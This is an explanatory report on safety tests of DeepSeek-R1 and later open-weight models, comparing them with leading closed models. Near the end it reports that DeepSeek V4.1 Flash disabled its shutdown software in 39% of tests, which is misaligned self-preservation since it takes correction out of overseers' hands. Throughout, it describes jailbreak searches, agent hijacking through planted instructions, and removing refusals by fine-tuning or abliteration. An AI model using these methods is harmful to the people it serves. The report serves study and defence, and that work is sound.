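# Safety findings on DeepSeek-R1, and whether fast followers ship less safe models

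## DeepSeek-R1 and what a safety test measures

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that before answering it writes out a long series of intermediate steps, checks them and sometimes starts over. OpenAI had released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, a few months earlier. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the trained parameters that determine a model's output, so anyone with enough hardware could download, run and modify it. Within weeks, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security startup Enkrypt AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival developer, had each reported that R1 had weak protection against misuse or none at all. Their reports raised the broader question of whether developers who catch up quickly ship less safe models than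 the leaders they follow.

### The release of R1

DeepSeek built R1 on its general-purpose model V3, which has 671 billion parameters and came out in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as the main ingredient. The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming and logic, a program checks the final answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, and placed above 96% of human contestants on the programming site Codeforces.

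Cisco's researchers described this performance as rivalling o1's. A later comparison of dates is consistent with that. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks to when the open-weight model's weights became public. By this count, R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's preview release of o1 in September 2024.

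The release shocked investors, and the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. R1's MIT License allowed broad use, modification and redistribution. According to *Beyond DeepSeek*, users adopted DeepSeek's models because they were free, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, even where a better model existed.

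A fast follower is a developer that reaches roughly the capability of the leading models within months of their release. R1 made such developers a practical concern for safety. A leading company can spend months testing a model and building filters around it, but that work limits misuse only until someone else offers the same abilities without the filters. R1 came out about four months after the leading models it roughly matched, and DeepSeek could not recall the weights once it had released them.

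### The lag in 2026

Estimates of the current interval depend on who measures it and how. On 1 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026) used a method from school testing. The method assumes that model *i* has an ability θᵢ, that task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). CAISI fitted these quantities to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

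DeepSeek's own figures imply a lag of about two months, which differs from CAISI's estimate because the two rely on different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI's estimate seems more reliable for DeepSeek, because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and developers cannot train on its private questions. It does not settle how far open-weight models trail in general. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best of them had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

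In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in computer attack skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

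The strongest closed models had just made a large jump in April 2026, and AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat it on the same schedule. Within weeks, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had a partial answer from a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. By October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had come closer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) placed it just below GPT-5.5, which dates from April. Some of the underlying scores come from only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief*.

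In the newest estimate, which is for general ability, Raschka put the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the count grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a lag of months is not unique to Chinese models, and R1's 130 days now looks ordinary. Leading laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case all of these estimates are too short.

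### Two layers of protection

Developers protect a model against misuse in two places. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour trained into the weights, and R1 has some. DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and used them to train a separate model to score the safety of new answers. It then rewarded R1 for answers that scored as safe, including both the written reasoning and the final reply. DeepSeek used rewards from scoring models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer use risked teaching R1 to exploit the scoring models' mistakes.

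System-level safeguards operate outside the model's weights. A company that hosts a model can use a second program to screen requests and answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, ban users, and tighten the filters when somebody finds a way through. These safeguards can substantially change a safety rating, as DeepSeek's own assessment of R1 shows. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared after the launch, rates the model by itself as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024. It rates the model with DeepSeek's risk control system as superior.

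People who download the weights and run them themselves get only the model. They can add their own filters, and a business serving customers has good reason to. Someone who intends to misuse the model does not, and can also remove its refusals. One way is fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of compliant answers. Another is abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning could compromise R1's protections, and AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. The developer cannot later repair copies that other people hold.

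For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no added filters, but tested the safeguards of the American models as the public gets them, with filters. This is a fair way to predict which model a malicious user would find more helpful, but a poor way to judge which company trained its model better to refuse, because only the American models had filters to back up their training. CAISI notes that Z.ai's or DeepSeek's hosted services might have given different results. It also treats its misuse scores for open-weight models as a lower bound, because they measure what a user can get by prompting but not by editing the weights.

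A low score is therefore less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one. It is still informative, because most users never modify a model and a developer's success in training refusals is some evidence of the effort it made.

### Attack success rate

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, for instance by framing the request as a story or role-play. Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model complied with under attack. Cisco drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400, and ran a program that searched automatically for jailbreaks. The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests on R1, an ASR of 100%.

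The rate depends heavily on how many times the attacker may try. Suppose that one attempt works with probability *p* and that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 20, this gives 88%, so by this measure a model that refuses nine times out of ten will usually comply at least once in 20 attempts.

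| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Results from two reports that allow different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable, even if both used HarmBench. Allowing many attempts also pushes attack success rates toward 100%, which shrinks the differences between models. If one model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, the first looks three times as bad after one attempt, but after 20 independent attempts the rates are 99.9% and 88%.

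The formula is only a guide, because requests differ in difficulty and attempts are rarely independent. Two models could each comply with 10% of single attempts on average, one because it has a 10% chance of complying with every request, and the other because it always answers a tenth of the requests and never answers the rest. After twenty attempts per request, the first model would have complied with about 88% of the requests and the second with still only 10%. A search that learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, and a set of near-identical tricks will do worse. Cisco set the randomness of the models' output to zero, so repeating an identical prompt would have gained it little and its search had to vary the wording. At ordinary settings, plain repetition can be enough. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals with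 a small number of repeat attempts.

CAISI chooses the attack differently. It tested AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email. For each model, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured the most effective one on new scenarios. Because the resulting rate covers only one attack, it will generally be lower than a rate for the same model that counts a request as broken if any of 31 attacks succeeds.

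An ASR that records only whether the model complied doesn't measure how useful the reply was. A model may comply and still give no useful information. CAISI counted the relevant details in each reply and found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

### Four meanings of "less safe"

"Less safe" can mean at least four things in the debate over R1 and its successors, and no single score covers them all.

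The most familiar safety problem is that a model answers misuse requests, such as a request for a working cyberattack. Jailbreak tests measure this, but whether a model refuses depends a good deal on the form of the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber questions but refused none of ten tasks that asked it, as an agent, to build exploits for known software flaws.

Agent hijacking occurs when instructions hidden in an email, file or web page divert an agent from its user's task. The user is the victim here, not the attacker as in a misuse test, and so has no reason to remove safeguards from the model's weights. The argument that open-weight safeguards can be removed therefore hardly applies to hijacking scores, though it matters a great deal for misuse scores. The same model can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. None of the public attacks hijacked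 GLM-5.2, which had never refused to build an exploit.

A developer may also release a model with little testing, or publish little about the testing it did. Prompting the model can't reveal this, because it is a fact about the company's conduct. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on safeguards or agent security for GLM-5.2. A model released this way may still refuse harmful requests well, but if its weights are open, outsiders often find out only after the release has become irreversible.

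Finally, a model may give politically controlled answers, repeating a government's positions or declining to discuss what the government forbids. CAISI scores this separately, and the result can depend on the language of the test. It found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Refusing to answer is a fault in this case, so a test that rewarded all refusals would give a model a better score for being censored.

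## The first red-team reports on R1, January and February 2025

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Cisco and Enkrypt AI both published red-team results for R1 on 31 January 2025, eleven days after its release, and Anthropic's chief executive described his company's test a few days later. All three reported that the model itself had weak safeguards, and figures DeepSeek published later that year largely support this. The early reports are much less reliable on how much R1 differed from its rivals and why.

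### Cisco's jailbreak test

The Cisco researchers came from Robust Intelligence, a security firm Cisco had bought the year before, and worked with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. Their automated search tried new wordings of the 50 HarmBench requests, software sorted refusals from answers, and people checked the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50. An attack that used only well-known tricks would have been a much easier test to pass, though Fortune (2025) described the 50 requests as common jailbreak prompts.

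Cisco published the other models' scores in a chart, and news outlets each reported only some of them. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* names all the models and gives the lowest score, 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* adds 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reports 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. The 86% must belong to OpenAI's GPT-4o, because HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* gives 64% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemini figure is the least certain, since HackSignal misreports Claude's score.

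| Model | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | ASR | 95% confidence interval | p-value for difference from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73–94% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 64% | 49–77% | below 0.001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23–51% | below 0.001 |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15–40% | below 0.001 |

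The attack succeeded on all 50 requests, but it could still fail on others. The 95% interval for its true success rate against R1 runs from about 93% to 100%. An attack with a true success rate of *p* would succeed on all 50 requests with probability *p*⁵⁰, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 0.929.

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the chance of a gap at least this large if two models were equally vulnerable. R1 and Llama went through 100 trials between them, and the attack failed in two, both on Llama. If the two failures had fallen at random, the chance of both landing on the same model would have been

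2 × C(50, 2) / C(100, 2) = 2 × 1,225 / 4,950 ≈ 0.49,

where C(*n*, 2) is the number of ways to choose two trials out of *n*. A gap like the one between R1 and Llama would therefore appear about half the time by luck alone. The gap to GPT-4o is probably real but modest. The gap to o1-preview, 37 requests out of 50, is far too large to be luck.

In Cisco's tests, R1 resisted attacks about as poorly as Llama, then a leading American open-weight model, and not much worse than GPT-4o. The results don't support the common reading that R1 was uniquely unprotected. o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much harder to break by the same method, although filters on their developers' servers may have helped. Cisco did not state whether it ran R1's weights itself or used a hosted service, or how many attempts the search made on each request.

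Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests models in a similar way, and its post recommends that businesses buy protection from third parties. This commercial interest is a good reason to discount the post's framing, which contrasts R1 "starkly" with other leading models even though one of them resisted only two requests. It is a weaker reason to doubt the count of 50, because DeepSeek later attacked R1 with its own jailbreaks and also succeeded at a very high rate.

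### Enkrypt AI's multiples

Enkrypt AI mostly compared R1 with other models. The headline of its press release was that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to generate harmful content (Enkrypt AI, 2025). The full results, in its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), also include R1's own rates and comparisons with two other models.

| Test | R1's rate | Compared with o1 | Compared with Claude 3 Opus | Compared with GPT-4o |
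|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | 11 times | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| Insecure code | 78% | 4.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| Chemical, biological and cyber content | 13% | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | 2.5 times | Claude produced almost none | 4.5 times |
| Bias | 83% | similar | 3 times | similar |

A large multiple can come from a low rate in the comparison model. R1's 45% rate of harmful content was 11 times o1's, which implies about 4% for o1, and 2.5 times GPT-4o's, which implies about 18%. For insecure code, the implied rate for GPT-4o is 62%, so both it and R1 failed most of the time. In each category, Enkrypt AI's summary used the comparison model that gave the largest multiple it had calculated: o1 for harmful content, GPT-4o for toxicity and Claude 3 Opus for bias. The summary does not mention that R1 was about as biased as both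 OpenAI models.

The published examples also raise doubts about what counted as a failure. The sample for insecure code is a short program for DOS, an operating system from the 1980s, that stays in memory after it finishes. Some old viruses did this, but so did many ordinary utilities. The sample for weapons content explains how mustard gas binds to DNA, which is textbook biochemistry and does not help anyone make or use the gas. The press release called it "a clear biosecurity threat". It also said that R1 had drafted a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organisations, but the sample discusses how recruiters work and is framed as advice on countering them.

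The sample for bias is more convincing. R1 was asked to write profiles of two invented job applicants from little more than their names, and to recommend one for an executive job and the other for a menial job. It gave Kristen Baker an MBA and the executive job, and Maria Rodriguez a high-school diploma and the menial job.

Enkrypt AI did not publish the number of prompts behind each rate, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals. The company sells a platform for detecting and removing the kinds of risk it reported. It had several comparison models to choose from and used a loose standard for harm, so it could have reached an alarming headline without misreporting any results. The rates are rough evidence that R1 complied more often than the three other models, but they do not measure how much dangerous help it gave.

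In the same month, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with a newer OpenAI model and also found a large gap. R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as o3-mini, and its unsafe responses were more detailed and easier to recognise as unsafe. OpenAI's service rejected some test prompts as policy violations, and the researchers think this may have contributed substantially to o3-mini's score. Part of the gap may therefore have come from a system-level safeguard rather than the model.

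### Anthropic's bioweapons test

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a narrower test on the podcast ChinaTalk in early February 2025. Anthropic checks whether models will produce information about biological weapons that a person could not find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating this information. He also said he did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next.

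These two statements are compatible because a model adds to the danger of biological weapons only if it answers questions about them and its answers contain useful information that is hard to find elsewhere. Amodei reported that DeepSeek's model answered, but he gave no measure of how accurate or useful its answers were.

He also gave no score for any model, did not describe the protocol and did not name the version tested. Anthropic later confirmed some of what he had said. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote in them that R1 provided information about biological weapons even to users who expressed harmful intent, but described this as no immediate threat. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave evidence to Congress. Clark (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's systems had the same risks as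 American ones but lacked the measures that American companies use to reduce them. In a follow-up question (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), Representative Haley Stevens summarised Clark as saying that R1 answered such questions with "minimal refusal". Her wording is a little weaker than "absolutely no blocks". Anthropic does not appear to have published a protocol or a score since.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested R1 on HarmBench's requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, without a jailbreak, and an automated judge rated 46% of the replies harmful. This is only a rough check on Amodei's phrase, because HarmBench's questions differ from Anthropic's and R1 can give a harmless reply without refusing. But the result suggests that R1 had some protection in this area and that the phrase does not apply to every dangerous question.

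Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei argued in the same interview for tighter controls on chip exports to China. His stake in the matter is more important than Cisco's because he offered no data that others could check. His remark that current models were not dangerous makes his account more credible, since it weakens the case for alarm about DeepSeek, though it also reassured people about Anthropic's own products.

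### DeepSeek's own evaluation

DeepSeek's most detailed response was a safety section in the version of its paper that *Nature* published in 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added details about safety in response to the reviewers' requests for changes. The section includes benchmark results from April 2025, so at least some of the testing took place after R1's release.

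DeepSeek's researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o classified every answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection, and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample. The researchers then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates and ran the test again.

| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Rejections, jailbreaks |
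|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

DeepSeek describes R1 without its filter as comparable to GPT-4o. This is fair for direct questions, where the two models differ by about three percentage points, but under jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. Unlike Cisco's attack, the jailbreak templates were not tailored to each request, yet they still drew unsafe answers from R1 in 86% of cases. This result strongly supports Cisco's finding about R1 because it comes from the company with the most to lose by reporting it. The gap between R1 and GPT-4o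 was also wider than Cisco found, probably because models differ more under a weaker attack.

The filter first checks the user's message against a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a list of safety standards, and V3 judges whether to retract the answer. With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to direct questions, presumably because jailbreak templates contain a lot of suspicious wording. But it also refused often. It rejected 27% of even the direct questions, against 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had about the same share of unsafe answers.

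The scores for closed models reflect whatever filters their developers use, so the fairest comparison is with R1 plus its filter. DeepSeek's hosted service did well on that comparison. But the filter does not come with the weights, and *DeepSeek-R1* recommends that anyone offering R1 as a service build a similar one.

DeepSeek also reported scores on six public benchmarks. It ran two of them itself, including HarmBench, and took the other four scores from HELM, an independent evaluation platform. R1 scored about 95% or higher on five of the six, but only 35% on HarmBench without the filter. DeepSeek attributes the low score to copyright, and gives the example of R1 writing out song lyrics on request. Copyright can't be the full explanation, because *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* covered six HarmBench categories other than copyright, and the judge still found 30% of R1's replies to direct requests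 harmful. For requests about cybercrime, the figure was 42.5%.

Even if R1 had refused harmful requests reliably, people could still have removed its safeguards by modifying its weights. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025) found that this was easy to do. It found the same for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed models that developers let customers fine-tune at the time.

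### Whether reasoning training weakened refusals

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (the model checks its own written reasoning) and distillation (a small model learns from a larger one's answers). A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little effort into safeguards. Cisco's vice-president DJ Sampath came close to saying this when he told *WIRED* that "the investment has perhaps not gone into" safety and security, a remark quoted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*.

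If reasoning training itself erodes refusals, every fast follower that copies the method will have the same problem, but developers can avoid it by doing more safety training if DeepSeek merely neglected safeguards.

Cisco's test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it did not include V3 or an earlier version of R1. Its other results are weak evidence against the training methods being the cause, since the attack also worked on most requests to Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. Distillation is an especially unlikely cause because, according to Cisco's own post, DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from the full one.

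Several later studies did compare R1 with V3, and most found R1 less safe. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested both models on 200 direct HarmBench requests and found harmful replies from R1 in 30% of cases and from V3 in 18%, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. About half of R1's additional harmful replies were to chemical and biological requests, where the rate rose from 3.6% to 46.4%. The rate for harassment requests did not change. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) also rated R1 riskier than V3, and found that DeepSeek's language models handled direct harmful requests well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks.

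*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), however, found that R1 refused more risky questions than V3 (67.6% versus 59.8%), and that almost none of either model's answers were harmful. The language and the choice of questions may explain why this result differs from those of other studies, so the finding that R1 is less safe than V3 applies most clearly to English.

Part of the gap comes from R1 showing its reasoning. On HarmBench, where higher scores are safer, DeepSeek reported 67% for V3 and 35% for R1 without the filter. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning and scored only the final answer, R1 got 58%. Harmful material in the reasoning, sometimes followed by an acceptable answer, thus accounted for about 23 of the 32 points. Users can read the reasoning, so this is a weakness, but it differs from failing to refuse in the final answer.

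A more basic flaw in the comparison is that DeepSeek made both V3 and R1 from the same underlying model, V3-Base, rather than training R1 from V3. R1 had more reasoning training than V3, but it may also have had less safety training, or a different kind. Separating the effects of reasoning and safety training would require testing the same model's refusals just before and just after its reasoning training. DeepSeek kept several intermediate versions of R1 and published their scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but not in safety.

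Other evidence suggests that a model can reason and still refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's o1 models, which are reasoning models, resisted jailbreaks best in Cisco's test. In DeepSeek's test, o1 did better than every other model except DeepSeek's own with the filter on, though filters may have helped o1 too. In Cisco's 2026 test of 15 closed models, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. This result concerns reasoning during use, not the effect of training, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning generally makes models easier to break.

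The most direct evidence that DeepSeek neglected safety is that later training fixed much of the problem. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that smaller versions of R1 given additional safety training refused harmful requests without losing reasoning ability. Some of the new refusals may be excessive. In one published example, the original model answered a question about ways of executing a person by listing historical and current methods, and the retrained model refused. Even so, the result suggests that DeepSeek could have released a safer R1 with little loss of performance. Reasoning training may still have weakened R1's refusals, which would have made the missing safety work more necessary.

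## Later comparisons of followers and leaders, 2025–2026

R1 was one release from one company. If DeepSeek had merely neglected safeguards, it could have added them to later models, and other Chinese developers could have learned from the criticism. By late 2026, government institutes, nonprofits and security companies had tested several newer Chinese models, sometimes alongside American ones.

### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

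On 30 September 2025, CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI rated R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

Agents based on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to an attacker in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models.

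CAISI had a political reason to present DeepSeek unfavourably. Its announcement quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates", and describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership. The jailbreak result is still credible, because DeepSeek itself measured a gap almost as large between the original R1 and o1. CAISI has also since published favourable results about another Chinese model.

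OpenAI's gpt-oss is the most informative American model in the comparison because its weights are public. If it resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5, then releasing a model's weights does not by itself make it easy to jailbreak. CAISI's announcement does not report gpt-oss separately from the other American models. Ticong reports that the American models complied in 5–12% of cases. gpt-oss did nearly as well as the closed models if that range includes it.

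Cisco also found that the larger version of gpt-oss resisted single-message attacks relatively well, but concluded that no open-weight model gives adequate protection over a long conversation without added controls. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests, but its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) showed that adversaries could disable some of this behaviour by training the model further.

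### Chinese models in 2026

Recent Chinese models refuse direct requests much more reliably than R1, which gave unsafe answers to 25% of the direct questions in DeepSeek's own test. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the nonprofit FAR.AI report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But their jailbreak attacks succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every domain, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

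One of the successful jailbreaks was already public. It was written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek could have found this weakness before release by trying known attacks, so the result points to a lack of effort more than to a hard technical problem. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official service, so its tests included any filters DeepSeek provides there.

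Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro showed the same pattern six months later. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under jailbreak attacks. Moonshot had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities before releasing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This could limit the harm from a jailbreak.

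Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in several of CAISI's tests. All the public hijacking attacks failed against it. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This search covered only one malicious task, so it is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks. GLM-5.2 also mostly continued to refuse openly malicious cyber requests when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

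GLM-5.2 was weaker on biology. It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not score the accuracy of these answers, so the result does not show how much they would help someone build a weapon.

Other testers were less favourable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive cyber work or dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Such consistent refusal is safer in one respect, but it could also hinder legitimate security research.

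GLM-5.2 scored 47 in July 2026 on the security company F5's index of resistance to common attacks, where higher is safer. Two other Chinese open-weight models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, scored 74 and 81, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93. These scores do not contradict CAISI's findings, because CAISI compared GLM-5.2 only with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. F5 sells security products, but large differences in scores among Chinese models do not obviously help it sell them.

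Models from a single company can differ just as much. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% of the time against V3.2-Speciale, a variant DeepSeek built for harder reasoning. Without jailbreaks, the rates were 0.3% and 11.7%. As with R1 and V3, the cause could be the reasoning training or a lack of safety training.

In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The model was capable enough for this to be a practical concern, completing a full simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average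 of 20. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

In the joint test, the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do. The test therefore compares the models' abilities, and does not show that Kimi K3 was more likely to help than the American models.

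Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a different risk, that an agent exceeds its instructions or resists human control. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several scenarios, including blackmail and access to dangerous tools. However, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. These results show progress at DeepSeek, but they do not show how it compares with the leaders.

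### Differences among American developers

The established American companies do not all do fairly well on safety, though they should if catching up quickly were the main cause of weak safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected scores from the October 2025 release of HELM Safety, a set of five benchmarks that Stanford University runs. Higher scores mean safer models.

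| Model | HarmBench | Average of all five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The averages understate how much the models differ, because all six scored at least 0.92 on each of the four benchmarks other than HarmBench. HarmBench accounts for almost 90% of the difference between R1's average and GPT-5's.

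xAI's Grok-4 scored below R1, but the order of these two is uncertain because differences in how testers run HarmBench can change a score by more than the 7 points between them. DeepSeek's own run gave R1 35%, 12 points below HELM's result. The gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5 is much too large for such differences to explain.

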